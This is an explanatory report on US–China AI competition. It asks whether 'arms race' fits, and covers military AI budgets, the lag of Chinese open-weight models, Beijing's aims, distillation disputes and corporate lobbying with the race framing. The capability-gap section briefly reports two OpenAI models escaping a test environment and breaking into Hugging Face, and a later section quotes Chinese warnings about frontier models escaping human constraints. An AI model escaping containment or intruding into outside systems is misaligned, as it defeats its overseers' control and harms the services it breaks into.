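# The US–China AI Arms Race: The Framing, Its Effects on Policy, and How a State Can Limit AI's Harms While Gaining Its Benefits

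## What does "AI arms race" mean, and where did the phrase come from?

Politicians, company executives and journalists often call the development of artificial intelligence (AI) in the United States and China an "AI arms race". The term "arms race" comes from military history, but private companies build AI, mostly for civilian customers. Scholars of international relations use the term more narrowly, and tend to think that it could fit the military part of the competition but misdescribes the rest.

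### The technology

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time. A company makes one by training a very large program on huge quantities of data. Training the model and running it for users both take compute, or computing power, which comes mostly from advanced chips in data centres. Arguments about AI are often about chips because chips are physical goods that a government can try to stop at a border.

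When people talk of "winning", the prize they usually have in mind is artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches capable humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Definitions vary. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, requires only human-level cognitive abilities, while Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, require performance on most cognitive tasks at least as good as that of the most competent people. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Rendall and colleagues suggest it might be as far ahead of people as people are of frogs or fieldmice. Some researchers expect superintelligence to follow AGI quickly, because AI that can do AI research could help to build a better successor, which could then do the same. They call this an intelligence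 explosion. Sceptics reply that even brilliant ideas have to go through procurement and production before they change anything.

AI is also a general-purpose technology, used across the economy and improved over decades. *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021), by the defence analyst Paul Scharre, likens it to electricity, the internal combustion engine and computer networks. A country gains from such a technology mainly through diffusion, its spread into everyday use by firms, government and the armed forces. Scharre cites industrialisation as a precedent. Britain and Germany, which industrialised early, more than doubled their national product per head between 1830 and 1890, while Russia's grew by only 7 percent, and military power shifted towards the countries that had grown richer.

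### What counts as an arms race

An arms race is a competition in which states build up military power in response to each other. Between 1897 and 1914, for instance, the growth of the German navy alarmed Britain, and the two countries began an expensive contest to build battleships. The United States and the Soviet Union later did the same with nuclear weapons.

Researchers need a stricter definition to distinguish an arms race from ordinary military spending. Scharre uses the test Michael Wallace proposed in 1979. Two or more countries must increase their military spending at abnormal rates at the same time, because of their rivalry rather than unrelated forces at home. Their foreign and defence policies must depend heavily on each other, and their capabilities must be roughly comparable. Wallace put normal growth at 4 to 5 percent a year after inflation. In an arms race, he put it above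 10 percent and found it can reach 20 or 25. Other scholars use a different threshold or give no number, but rapid growth above the normal level is a common criterion.

The test deliberately excludes modernisation. Buying new technology for its forces, even with a particular rival in mind, does not by itself put a country in an arms race. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) similarly distinguishes reciprocal competition from two countries modernising in parallel.

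The broader concept behind an arms race is the security dilemma, in which one state's efforts to make itself safer make others feel less safe, and they respond in kind. Robert Jervis set out the standard version of the concept in 1978. The first state may intend nothing aggressive, but its neighbours see only the new weapons and have to guess at its intentions. Scharre gives the example of poison gas in the First World War. Fear of French work on gas helped to spur the German programme, and both armies ended up with a weapon that added to the suffering and gave neither much of an advantage. Charles Glaser has pointed out that making a rival less secure is not always a mistake, since it can deter an attack. But the rival's response can leave both sides where they began or worse off.

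Scharre thinks "security dilemma" describes military AI better than "arms race" does, because a security dilemma doesn't require a surge in spending. He quotes Robert Work, a former US deputy secretary of defence, who asked how the United States should respond if a competitor hands decisions over to machines that decide faster, even if they decide badly.

### Setting AI against the definition

Early critics of the phrase began with economics. Justin Sherman, then a fellow at the think tank New America, argued in Nextgov's *Don't Call It an 'Arms Race'* (2019) that the two countries' AI industries were too entangled for a winner-take-all contest. Chinese companies had invested billions of dollars in American AI firms, American companies relied on Chinese manufacturing, and researchers from both countries wrote papers together. Some of this evidence is dated because it predates the Biden administration's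 restrictions on exporting advanced chips to China. Sherman also gave an example that holds up better, which is that a system that improves cancer prediction can help patients in both countries without either country losing. In a longer essay, which HSToday summarised, Sherman added that "AI" covers many different technologies, so it is unclear what single thing the countries could be racing for.

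An AI arms race is also hard to measure. James Lewis, writing for the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA), observes that anyone could follow earlier arms races by counting battleships or missiles. For AI, possible measures include research spending, the number of researchers, chip production, business adoption and the number of military systems that use AI. Nobody agrees on which of these matter for strategic advantage, and Lewis thinks an author can support any story by choosing among them selectively. Rendall and colleagues, who take the danger of a race far more seriously than Lewis does, agree that AI "escapes easy counting" and add that tests of what the models can do are also imprecise. This worries them because two governments that cannot measure each other's strength may both conclude that they would win a war.

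Critics also object that an AI race has no clear finish line. In *Artificial Intelligence Isn't an Arms Race*, Pascal and Hwang (2019) asked what a country would be racing towards, and found it far from clear what "winning" would mean. In *The AI Race Isn't Real*, the law professors Arbel and Tokson (2026) go further. They argue that AI has no endpoint like the Moon landing that ended the space race, and that discoveries leak to competitors so quickly that a lead seldom lasts. On their account, a country could win for good only by permanently disabling its rival.

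This is a good objection to the word "race", but a weaker one to "arms race", because arms races in the scholarly sense never had a finish line either. No number of battleships would have ended the contest between Britain and Germany. People who expect an intelligence explosion, in which the first country to reach superintelligence gains a permanent lead, are the most likely to believe that AI has a finish line. Arbel and Tokson consider that case and doubt it, because returns in technology usually diminish. AGI is also a poor finish line. Rendall and colleagues note that a few researchers maintain it has already arrived, while others expect it to take years.

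### The military part

The US and Chinese armed forces may still be competing. Pascal and Hwang thought it was worth spending money to keep the United States ahead in military and intelligence uses of AI, but they objected to letting those uses dominate the country's whole approach to AI.

The clearest evidence that one side believes it is in a race is a memorandum of 9 January 2026 from Pete Hegseth, head of the Department of War, formerly the Department of Defense (Department of War, 2026). "Military AI is going to be a race for the foreseeable future", Hegseth wrote, "and therefore speed wins." The memorandum also uses the phrase "AI arms race". To speed up adoption, it requires the department's AI office to get the newest commercial models to the forces within 30 days of their public release, and it allows a monthly board to waive any rule not set by statute.

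Scharre thought the "arms race" label didn't fit the level of spending. By one estimate, the Pentagon spent about $5 billion on AI research and development in fiscal year 2020, or 0.7 percent of its budget. In an interview with Luisa Rodriguez, Scharre put the share at roughly 1 percent and called the contest an "adoption competition" that will be won by the side whose organisations learn to use the technology.

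More recent figures fit that view less well. In April 2026, the Pentagon requested $54.6 billion for its Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, which had received $225.9 million the year before, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon officials broadly detail $55 billion drone plan under DAWG* (2026). This roughly 240-fold increase overstates the change, because other offices were already buying autonomous systems. In a fairer comparison, DefenseScoop (2026) reports that the Pentagon requested $13.4 billion for autonomous systems in fiscal 2026 and $53.6 billion for autonomy, drones and related logistics in fiscal 2027. The request roughly quadrupled, though the categories do not quite match.

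The group's $54.6 billion was only a request, though, and all but $1 billion of it depended on a separate one-off spending bill, an arrangement Breaking Defense called a gamble. The Senate committee that writes the regular defence bill proposed much less. Senate Appropriations Committee Republicans' *Defense, 2027*, a summary of that bill, lists an extra $3 billion for the group and $6.2 billion for drones and counter-drone systems altogether. Even the full $54.6 billion would have been under 4 percent of the $1.5 trillion the Pentagon wanted in total, and many drones use little AI.

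Under Wallace's test, a surge in American spending is an arms race only if China's spending rises at the same time and in response to it. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology estimated in October 2021 that the Chinese military spent more than $1.6 billion a year on AI, but that estimate is too old to settle whether China's spending is rising in this way. In his memorandum, Hegseth names no rival country, only "adversaries", and attributes the race to the pace of commercial innovation in America's private sector, which Wallace would have counted as a domestic cause. The Pentagon's drone programme looks more like a response to China, since its predecessor, Replicator, was buying cheap drones particularly for the Pacific.

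So the military competition is real, but whether it is an arms race in the strict sense depends on Chinese spending that outsiders cannot easily see. Hatz reviewed 43 works comparing AI with nuclear technology and found a similar view among scholars. They tend to reject "arms race" as a label for AI competition as a whole, mainly because AI is a general-purpose technology, but accept that the wider competition could include an arms race in military applications.

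### Five contests

If "arms race" covers at most one part, the other parts need names. Kahl and Mitre, in *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think*, separate five contests between the United States and China:

1. Companies compete to build the most capable models, with AGI as the prize.
2. Armed forces and intelligence agencies compete to put AI to use.
3. Firms across each economy, from factories to hospitals and banks, compete to adopt it while their governments manage the disruption.
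4. Both countries compete to supply the rest of the world with chips, data centres, models and technical standards.
5. Both are tempted to cut corners on safety to save time. Kahl and Mitre call this the race to the bottom, and the aim is to stay out of it.

A country can lead in one of these and trail in another, so who is ahead depends on which one is meant. Kahl and Mitre think American companies have a narrow lead in the pursuit of AGI, with the best Chinese models only months behind. They see the United States as behind in industry's adoption of AI, where China leads the world in installing industrial robots and is pioneering "dark factories", which run day and night without human workers.

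The races also call for different policies. Strict export controls on chips may protect a lead in models, but they don't put robots into American factories. Kahl and Mitre propose tax credits and grants for that. The race to the bottom is unlike the other four because a country gains nothing by winning it.

### How the phrase spread

Lewis writes that the term "arms race" became prominent in the late nineteenth century, when Britain and its European competitors were building up their navies. It came back with German rearmament in the 1930s and again with nuclear weapons in the 1950s and 1960s.

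The phrase "AI arms race" began as a warning about weapons. In 2015, AI and robotics researchers signed an open letter against autonomous weapons, asking whether humanity would "start a global AI arms race" or prevent one. China soon became the expected opponent. In March 2016, a Google system beat the champion Lee Sedol at the board game Go as more than 280 million people watched, most of them Chinese. In July 2017, as an essay from the think tank Brookings recounts, Beijing published its New Generation AI Development Plan, which called for China to catch up in AI by 2020.

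American officials were at first unsure whether the label applied. In 2018 Michael Griffin, then an under secretary of defence, said "There might be an artificial intelligence arms race, but we're not yet in it." In late 2019 the presidential candidate Andrew Yang told a debate audience that the country was "potentially losing the AI arms race to China". That November the National Security Commission on AI, which Congress had set up, used milder language in its interim report, referring to "the emerging strategic competition with China". Its final report followed in March 2021.

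Over the next few years the object of the race changed from AI in general to AGI. In November 2024 another congressional body, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" for "racing to and acquiring" AGI. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that works through problems step by step, only four months after OpenAI introduced its first such model. That January the head of the American firm Scale AI also took out a full-page newspaper advertisement with the message "America Must Win the AI War", according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. The White House called its AI Action Plan of July 2025 "Winning the Race".

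By the autumn of 2026, the language had shifted again, this time to superintelligence. In September, President Trump said "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" but didn't specify what the winner would gain. In October, Rendall and colleagues wrote of "racing to superintelligence" and argued that the United States should avoid provoking such a race.

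## Are the United States and China running the same race?

Companies in both countries are trying to build AGI, and the best Chinese models trail the best American ones by months. The governments differ more than the companies do. Beijing's plans focus mainly on using AI in factories, hospitals and public services. Shortages of chips and money also limit what Chinese companies can attempt at the frontier, and it is hard to tell how much of Beijing's focus on applications would remain if those shortages ended.

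### Model capability

Most estimates of China's position compare open-weight models, whose trained parameters (weights) anyone can download and run, with closed models, which customers can use only through the developer's service. This comparison gives some indication of how the two countries compare because the leading Chinese companies publish their weights and most of the top American ones do not.

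On 3 December 2026, *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) put Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best Chinese open-weight model, 93 days behind the best public closed models, and Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, 177 days behind. Raschka measures the lag by finding when a closed model first reached the open model's benchmark score and counting the days.

The estimated lag is longer for cybersecurity. In October 2026, the research group Epoch AI put it at six to seven months on its page *Open-weight models*. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, in July. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that they matched closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, AISI had measured a gap of six to ten months.

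Estimates of the lag differ partly because the tests measure different things. Epoch AI finds Chinese models further behind in cybersecurity than in general capability. From January to May 2026, they lagged by an average of only four months on its general capability index.

The measured gap also depends on whether a test's questions are public. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, put open models four to six months behind on public tests but eight to ten months behind on private ones. Developers can tune a model towards a public test, or train on its questions by accident, so a single good score can mislead. Zhou (2026), in *From Technological Change to Global Governance*, reports that GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Zhipu, came first in the world on one test of finding software flaws, ahead of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's Mythos 5. That result is compatible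 with Chinese models trailing by half a year across cybersecurity as a whole.

The measured gap also changes with release dates. When Kimi K3.1 Pro came out on 23 October, it scored 55 on the testing firm Artificial Analysis's index, ahead of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and three points behind the leader, Claude Opus 5.5 (Willison, 2026, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*). Six weeks later, EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026) put it 11 to 12 points behind the top closed models. Similarly, in July, analysts told the South China Morning Post that Kimi K3 could cut the gap to "weeks" (Shen, 2026, *Why China's open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety*). The newsletter Interconnects says open models are in "perpetual catch-up" because the best closed models keep making new and more valuable tasks possible. For a related reason, SemiAnalysis's *Are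 open models catching up?* argues that no single fixed set of benchmarks can measure the gap over several years.

All these figures leave out models that companies have built but not released. One such model came to light in July 2026, when two OpenAI models escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, the main website for sharing AI models. *Who Should Take the Blame if AI Gets Out of Control?* (Zhong, 2026) recounts that one of the two was an unreleased model more capable than OpenAI's flagship. In November, Axios reported that both Anthropic and OpenAI held models far more powerful than their public ones. Chinese companies may be holding models back too, but they have less compute, so they probably have fewer advances to hold back. The real gap is therefore likely to be longer than three months, though nobody outside the companies can say by how much. Unreleased models matter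 a great deal if the race is to reach AGI, because they can still speed up their developers' research, but they matter less if the race is over adoption, because factories and hospitals can't use them yet.

### Compute, investment and adoption

The American lead is much larger in spending. *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* (Chan, 2026), testimony given to a US House committee in April, compares the largest companies' spending. Alibaba, one of China's biggest AI companies, planned to invest more than $53 billion over three years, or about $18 billion a year. Microsoft spent about $80 billion in 2025. Together with Alphabet, Amazon and Meta, it planned to spend $650 billion in 2026, an average of more than $160 billion each. The comparison leaves out government money and differences in prices, but these would have to be very large to close the gap.

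For compute, Chan looks at chip supply rather than each country's total. Chinese firms supplied nearly 41 percent of the AI chips sold in China in 2025, according to the market research firm IDC. Before 2023, the American company Nvidia had at least 90 percent of that market. Huawei expected to make 750,000 of its newest AI chips in 2026, and another Chinese firm, Cambricon, planned 500,000. Individually, these chips are well behind Nvidia's best, so Huawei connects hundreds of its own into one system, which uses more electricity for the same work.

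China's main bottleneck is manufacturing. Export controls keep the most advanced chipmaking machines out of the country, so its factories must use older machines and expose each layer of a chip several times. This ruins more chips and raises the cost of the rest. Chan cites a report that Chinese factories aim to raise output from 20,000 advanced wafers a year to 100,000 within one to two years.

China has the advantage in electricity. It added over 540 gigawatts of generating capacity in 2025, about 80 percent of it solar and wind, while American data centres are on course to more than double their electricity demand between 2024 and 2030. Zhou writes that the industry now sees electricity, rather than chips, as the main limit on growth. This may be right for the United States, but Yang (2026) conceded in *The Stronger AI Becomes, What Do We Need More?*, published in a party magazine in June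 2026, that China still depends on foreign suppliers for high-end training chips.

The evidence on adoption is more mixed. Chan reports that Chinese models have overtaken American ones in total downloads on Hugging Face, and that Airbnb relies heavily on Alibaba's Qwen for its customer service agent. American companies still earn far more from their models. In robotics, the Chinese firm Unitree said it made more than 5,000 humanoid robots in 2025, while the American companies Waymo and Tesla lead in self-driving cars. These are weak measures of adoption, since a developer may download a model and never use it again, and a factory may buy a robot before it has a use for it. Any Chinese lead in adoption is therefore less certain than the American lead in compute.

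### What Beijing says it wants

China's government sets out its aims for AI in the 2017 development plan, the later "AI+" initiative and the 15th Five-Year Plan, which covers 2026 to 2030. Chan describes AI+ as an effort to build AI into manufacturing, health care, drug discovery, science, education and government services. The Five-Year Plan's outline, which Yang quotes, calls for extending AI+ by drawing on China's data, complete industrial base and many possible uses for the technology. The stated purpose is higher productivity and better government. The plan also gives priority to "embodied AI" (robots and other machines that act in the physical world) and calls for "extraordinary measures" to overcome export controls, above all in semiconductors. China's armed forces and security agencies also want AI for attack and defence.

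Yang adds a Marxist justification, in which AI is a new "production tool" that extends human labour and intelligence rather than another kind of mind. On this view, people who see AI as a being of its own may make strategic mistakes. An official who believed this would have little reason to race for superintelligence.

President Xi Jinping made four proposals at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2026, none of which was a call to reach AGI first. Zhong lists them as open innovation, keeping AI safe and controllable, exchange between civilisations, and better global governance.

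Chan concludes from plans like these that China's policymakers treat AI as a general-purpose technology and focus on efficiency, adoption and robotics, not on reaching AGI. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, of the University of Cambridge, read Beijing's policy similarly.

Chinese engineering fits this account. Many Chinese models use a "mixture of experts" design, which activates only some of a model's parameters for each piece of text. By Zhou's figures, Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters but uses only about 104 billion (under 4 percent) at a time. Chinese companies also use quantisation, which stores a model's numbers less precisely to save memory. American companies use such techniques too, but Chan thinks they are more central to Chinese work, largely because Chinese companies have so little compute.

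### Choice or necessity?

If Beijing prefers adoption only because it lacks chips, its preference could change as Chinese chips improve. If it prefers adoption for its own sake, it would use additional chips mostly to put more AI in factories.

An essay in American Affairs argues that China's choice is sincere, and that American readers shouldn't mistake it for settling for second place. In an interview published by the Harvard Kennedy School, a researcher similarly says that diffusion, not AGI, is the "end game". Beijing may also think the American strategy is a bad bet. *China's AI Strategy*, an essay by the Chinese scholar Di that was translated in October 2025, predicts that America's "AI bubble" will burst. The translator's note contrasts a "messianic" American pursuit of superintelligence with Beijing's pragmatism, but adds that Xi's faith in AI as a cure for China's problems is no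 less messianic.

Chan cites both the shortage of compute and capital and Beijing's priorities. Yang's article also supports both explanations. Yang says that being cut off from foreign technology can push China to find its own path instead of piling up compute and electricity as the West does. Yang also regrets that China has been better at following than at leading, and wants it to make the fundamental breakthroughs itself. A government with that ambition might well change course once it had the means.

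### The companies that want AGI

Chan notes that DeepSeek and Alibaba talk about achieving AGI. In the autumn of 2025 Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, went further and described a path to artificial superintelligence "capable of self-iteration and continuous evolution", NBC News reported in *China is starting to talk about AI superintelligence*. A 2025 note on the story by Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), whose researcher Helen Toner NBC interviewed, described Alibaba's position as a challenge to the belief that China cares only about practical applications.

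Zhipu has been the most explicit. In July 2026 its founder, Tang Jie, sent employees a letter announcing a two-year research programme called "Touch High", as TechNode's *Zhipu AI founder outlines Touch High plan for AGI research* (2026) reported. The technology outlet Zimubang (2026), in *China's Most Anthropic-Like Company Wants to Move "Three Mountains"*, lists its four parts:

- tasks that take an AI system hours or weeks to finish
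- teams of AI agents that divide up work as a company does
- models that train themselves completely
- safety and governance

Two days before the announcement, Zhipu had sold new shares worth HK$31.4 billion, about US$4 billion, and said it would spend the money by the end of 2027. That is a large sum for a start-up, though Microsoft spent 20 times as much in 2025. Zimubang adds that DeepSeek is now pursuing AGI too.

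The third part of Zhipu's programme would lead towards recursive self-improvement, the process that could drive an intelligence explosion. Tang says a first, limited version is already running. *Zhipu Founder Tang Jie: A Minimal Loop of Recursive Self-Improvement Has Appeared* (Lü, 2026) reports that in September Zhipu got a new model working on Chinese-made chips in two weeks and more than tripled the amount of work it could process. An agent running on another Zhipu model did most of the job. Tang said that full self-improvement was still far off, but that each completed task could become training material for the next model. *China's self-improving AI advances towards AGI* (Li, 2026) reports that by November Tang was calling self-improvement a critical path to AGI while warning that it would make human oversight harder. *Chinese researchers map out five-stage plan for AI to improve* (CNA,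 2026) describes a route to self-improving AI that researchers from leading Chinese universities and technology companies had also published.

Thibodeau, who follows the Chinese debate, has the impression that Chinese AI companies have come to believe in AGI but not yet in superintelligence (*Trump on superintelligence*, 2026, posted under the name jacquesthibs). If so, they may not expect a sudden leap that leaves everyone else behind.

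Chan's claim is mainly about policymakers, so these ambitions don't refute it. Leading companies in both countries want AGI, and both governments want their economies and armed forces to adopt AI faster. This undermines the common contrast between an America that chases AGI and a China that builds robots, which compares American companies with the Chinese government. The clearer differences are that American companies have far more compute and American politicians talk more openly about winning.

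Older evidence suggests that the Chinese government itself never ruled out AGI. CSET's *China's Advanced AI Research* examined work at some 30 organisations in fields named in the 2017 plan, including brain-inspired AI and brain–computer interfaces, and reported that China saw this research as moving towards general AI. State support for such research still falls well short of a race to build AGI.

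### The *Qiushi* essay

On 16 November 2026 *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, published *How to Respond to the Real Challenges of Global AI Governance*, a long essay under the name Qing Yuan. In one sentence, Qing Yuan (2026) warns that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that during an "intelligence explosion" AI could develop goals that differ from what humans expect and might even threaten human survival. Sheehan, quoted by Thibodeau, considers this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative Chinese outlet.

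It is easy to read too much into this sentence. Thibodeau notes that some Chinese readers take the phrase for "intelligence explosion" to mean, more loosely, a burst of intelligence, and that the essay may represent the journal's own view rather than a change of policy. But *Qiushi* repeated the passage on its website 11 days later, in *What Real Challenges Does Global AI Governance Face?* (2026), which makes it unlikely that the editors overlooked the wording.

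The rest of the essay contains little sign of racing. Qing Yuan recommends better tools for detecting risks, emergency response systems and permanent human control, and doesn't urge China to reach an intelligence explosion first. The author also wants countries to build trust by starting with less sensitive subjects, such as climate warnings, public health and disaster relief. But Qing Yuan never proposes slowing down, and asks governments to leave industry room to experiment. The author attacks "individual countries" for export controls and exclusive clubs, an obvious reference to the United States.

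Other Chinese officials and writers are alarmed by AI but refuse to slow down. After the Hugging Face break-in, Zhong wrote that more and more people regard loss of control as a real risk, but that the answer was to speed up governance, certainly not to stop developing AI. Zhong also blamed American policy for paying too little attention to safety. In September, China dismissed American warnings about human extinction as "fearmongering", according to Catherine Thorbecke's *AI Armageddon looks different from China* (The Straits Times, 2026). An essay that month by Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, didn't mention extinction. Thorbecke reports that Chen worried most about deepfakes and influence campaigns that could destabilise society, and then about cyberattacks. Thorbecke's later column, *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* (2026), adds that Beijing sees calls to slow AI as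 an attempt to hold China back.

So the *Qiushi* essay is better evidence of alarm than of racing. It still matters to the question of racing, because a leadership that took an intelligence explosion seriously would have reason to fear coming second as well as to seek limits, though Qing Yuan draws only the conclusion about limits.

### Distillation

American officials have another explanation for China's progress. They say Chinese companies copied American models through distillation, in which a developer sends a stronger model a very large number of questions and trains its own model to produce similar answers. The developer never sees the stronger model's parameters, but its own model picks up some of the same skills with much less compute. Companies often distill their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions.

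Chan told the House committee in April that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had all documented distillation campaigns, some run through networks of accounts that hid who was querying the models. On 8 September three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an "industrial scale", The Next Web reported. Distillation isn't illegal in itself, but OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms of service restrict using it to build competing models.

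Chinese officials had already defended distillation as a standard technique in talks with the Americans in July, according to a Reuters report in November. Some Chinese scholars see American pressure on China's models as part of a longer pattern. Cai Cuihong, of Fudan University's Center for Global AI Innovative Governance, says that three successive US administrations have shared the premise that China is America's most important competitor in AI.

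People who know the subject disagree about how much distillation has helped Chinese companies catch up. An unnamed US official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason the gap has narrowed, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. Chan takes the second view, arguing that distillation can improve a model only so far and that Chinese companies have published real innovations that American researchers recognise. Chan also lists more efficient models, smuggled chips and the use of data centres abroad among the likely reasons Chinese companies have stayed close.

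The dispute is hard to settle from outside, but American companies may soon provide a test by keeping their best models to themselves, since nobody can distil a model they can't query. If distillation is the main cause of the catch-up, Chinese progress should then slow. If it continues at the same rate, the other explanations become more convincing.

### Signs of a state push for AGI

A Chinese government that decided to race for AGI would probably have to move compute from many firms to one or two, because China has too few chips to match several American companies at once. Yang praises China's "whole-nation system" for being able to pool resources in this way and avoid duplication. There is little sign that this is happening in frontier AI. In April Chan described Chinese start-ups as short of both compute and capital, and over the summer Moonshot, DeepSeek and Zhipu each released its own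 large model.

State funding for training would be another sign. Zhipu raised its US$4 billion by selling shares. The large public programmes that Chan describes have other purposes. One of them is a $138 billion venture capital fund with embodied AI as a key target. The Chinese effort that Chan compares to the Manhattan Project aims for self-sufficiency in semiconductors. It is ambiguous evidence, because the same factories could supply chips for running AI across the economy or for training AGI.

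Beijing could also make AGI an official target with a deadline, as its 2017 plan did for catching up in AI. Neither Chan nor Yang reports such a target in the new Five-Year Plan.

Greater secrecy is the sign that has come closest to appearing. In July 2026 Beijing was considering limits on foreign access to China's best open models, according to *Zhipu's founder makes the case for open frontier AI* (Popa, 2026). Tang, Zhipu's founder, argued publicly for keeping them open. In October Moonshot still promised to publish the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, China's strongest open model, and by December Raschka was counting it among the open models, so any limits had not stopped its release. If Beijing started a secret programme, it would need chips that Chinese companies are already short of, and outsiders might first notice slower releases from those companies.

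## Does the race framing drive policy?

In the race framing, US–China AI competition is a contest that one side wins and the other loses. American officials and companies have used this framing to argue for lighter regulation, larger military budgets, and both tighter and looser limits on chip sales. There is some evidence that it makes such measures easier to get adopted, but much less that it determines which measures people ask for.

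The race framing drives policy if it leads governments to adopt measures they would not otherwise adopt. Good evidence would be a decision that changed when someone brought up the race while everything else stayed the same, or private records in which officials gave the race as their reason. A policy that changed when officials revised their estimate of China would also help. Speeches are weaker evidence, because a politician who chose a policy for other reasons still gains by mentioning China.

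The repeal of President Biden's executive order on AI illustrates the difference. Donald Trump vowed before the 2024 election to repeal the order on his first day in office, according to Responsible Statecraft's *Forget regs, AI CEOs got a need for speed to 'beat China'*. He did so in January 2025, on the day DeepSeek released R1. David Sacks, then the White House's AI "czar", argued that R1 proved Trump right, because Biden had held American companies back without asking whether China would do the same. But R1 can't have caused a decision that Trump had announced months earlier. A more general fear of China might have, though Sacks's remark doesn't show whether it did.

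### The lobbying record

The main study of how companies have used the framing is *When the Chips Are Down* (2026), by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues. One of them drew on it for a long article in Transformer. The article follows the framing from 2017 onwards through advertisements, company submissions, testimony to Congress and government plans, tracing who invoked China, when, and what they wanted.

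Transformer discloses that its main funder is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, a foundation concerned with global catastrophic risks that also funds the centre where the article's author works. The disclosure does not cover the study. Such a funder might favour AI regulation, and the article criticises companies that oppose it. But the article also criticises two organisations that Open Philanthropy funded, naming CSET and RAND among those that spread the idea of a race to AGI in Washington.

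Companies cited competition with China to oppose regulation well before ChatGPT. In 2018, when senators questioned Mark Zuckerberg about Facebook's handling of personal data, he warned that restricting American work on technologies such as facial recognition would let Chinese competitors get ahead. In 2024, the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website opposing SB 1047, a California bill that would have required companies to test their most powerful models for safety before releasing them. The website urged Californians to contact their legislators and warned that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI".

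Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, as the bill's opponents wanted. But his main stated objection was that the bill singled out models by size and cost instead of by how risky their uses were. Opponents had also made ordinary economic arguments about innovation, and Responsible Statecraft's article suggests that appeals to national security work better in Washington than in a state capital. SB 1047 is therefore weak evidence that the race framing helped opponents of regulation, though it is good evidence that they thought it would.

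In March 2025, OpenAI responded to the US administration's request for comments on its planned AI Action Plan. Its submission mentioned China more than 30 times and in every proposal. OpenAI gave beating China as the reason to build data centres faster, use more AI in government and loosen copyright limits on training data. Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, quotes OpenAI's warning of a Chinese Communist Party "determined to overtake us by 2030". Abiri also quotes Google's submission, which described a global competition whose outcome policy would determine.

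The Action Plan, published that July, opened by declaring that the United States was in a race for "global dominance", and Axios' *Trump signs executive orders on AI exports and data centers* (2025) described it as centred on beating China. The plan called for removing regulatory barriers, discouraging state AI laws, speeding up the construction of data centres and buying more AI for government, especially the armed forces. Much of this matches what OpenAI had asked for. OpenAI's argument may have persuaded the administration, or the two may have wanted the same things all along. The second explanation is a serious possibility because Trump had appointed several technology investors and executives to run AI policy.

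Abiri, a law professor, calls the underlying argument the "Regulation Sacrifice". Its premise is that each extra month of speed is worth more to national security than any reduction in risk from oversight. To show how far the argument can go, Abiri cites a proposed ten-year ban on state AI regulation. Its supporters warned that without the ban, the United States would lose the AI arms race to China. The House of Representatives passed the ban in May 2025 as part of a large budget bill. The Senate then removed it by 99 votes to 1, which suggests that the race framing alone is not enough to decide policy.

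The most direct testimony that the framing changes minds comes from people who use it. The investor Marc Andreessen has described conversations in which policymakers favoured AI regulation until he brought up China, then said that American companies had to beat the Chinese. A senior fellow at New America told Transformer it was an "open secret" in Washington that adding the word China to a proposal gets it through. Shakeel Hashim, Transformer's editor and one of Ó hÉigeartaigh's co-authors, told Responsible Statecraft that experienced lobbyists keep talking about China "because it works".

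Lobbyists' spending gives some support to Hashim's inference. Meta gave more than $85 million to the American Edge Project, a group whose advertisements called AI regulation "pro-China legislation". Experienced lobbyists would be unlikely to spend so much on a message they thought useless. But they can misjudge what persuades people, and much of their spending may only give politicians who already agree with them a public justification. Steve Scalise, the House Republican leader, said his party would not support meaningful AI regulation because it wanted to preserve American technological dominance. His statement doesn't show whether he would have supported regulation if China had no AI.

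Nearly all this evidence is American. Abiri finds the same anti-regulatory argument in China, but researchers have no access to a comparable record of Chinese lobbying, so the framing's effect on decisions in Beijing is much harder to judge.

### How claims and spending reinforce each other

After R1's release, people in the US and China were commenting on the same model at the same time, which made it possible to compare how the framing worked in each country. *The ‘AI Arms Race’ is Unhinged* (Liu and Widder, 2026) compares four bodies of text from the following months. Two are from official sources, namely US government documents and articles from the Chinese state news site Xinhuanet. The other two are from Reddit and Zhihu, a Chinese question-and-answer site.

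Reactions to the hardware behind DeepSeek's R1 differed by audience. DeepSeek had trained the model on Nvidia's H800, a chip with reduced specifications that Nvidia designed to sell legally in China. American officials took DeepSeek's success as a sign that the export controls had gaps, and a House committee asked whether restricted chips were reaching China through Singapore. Xinhuanet concluded that the controls had failed and had only pushed Chinese firms to innovate. Engineers on Zhihu celebrated but pointed out that DeepSeek still depended on Nvidia's software. Reddit users talked about Nvidia's share price, which had just fallen enough in one day to cut the company's market value by nearly $600 billion.

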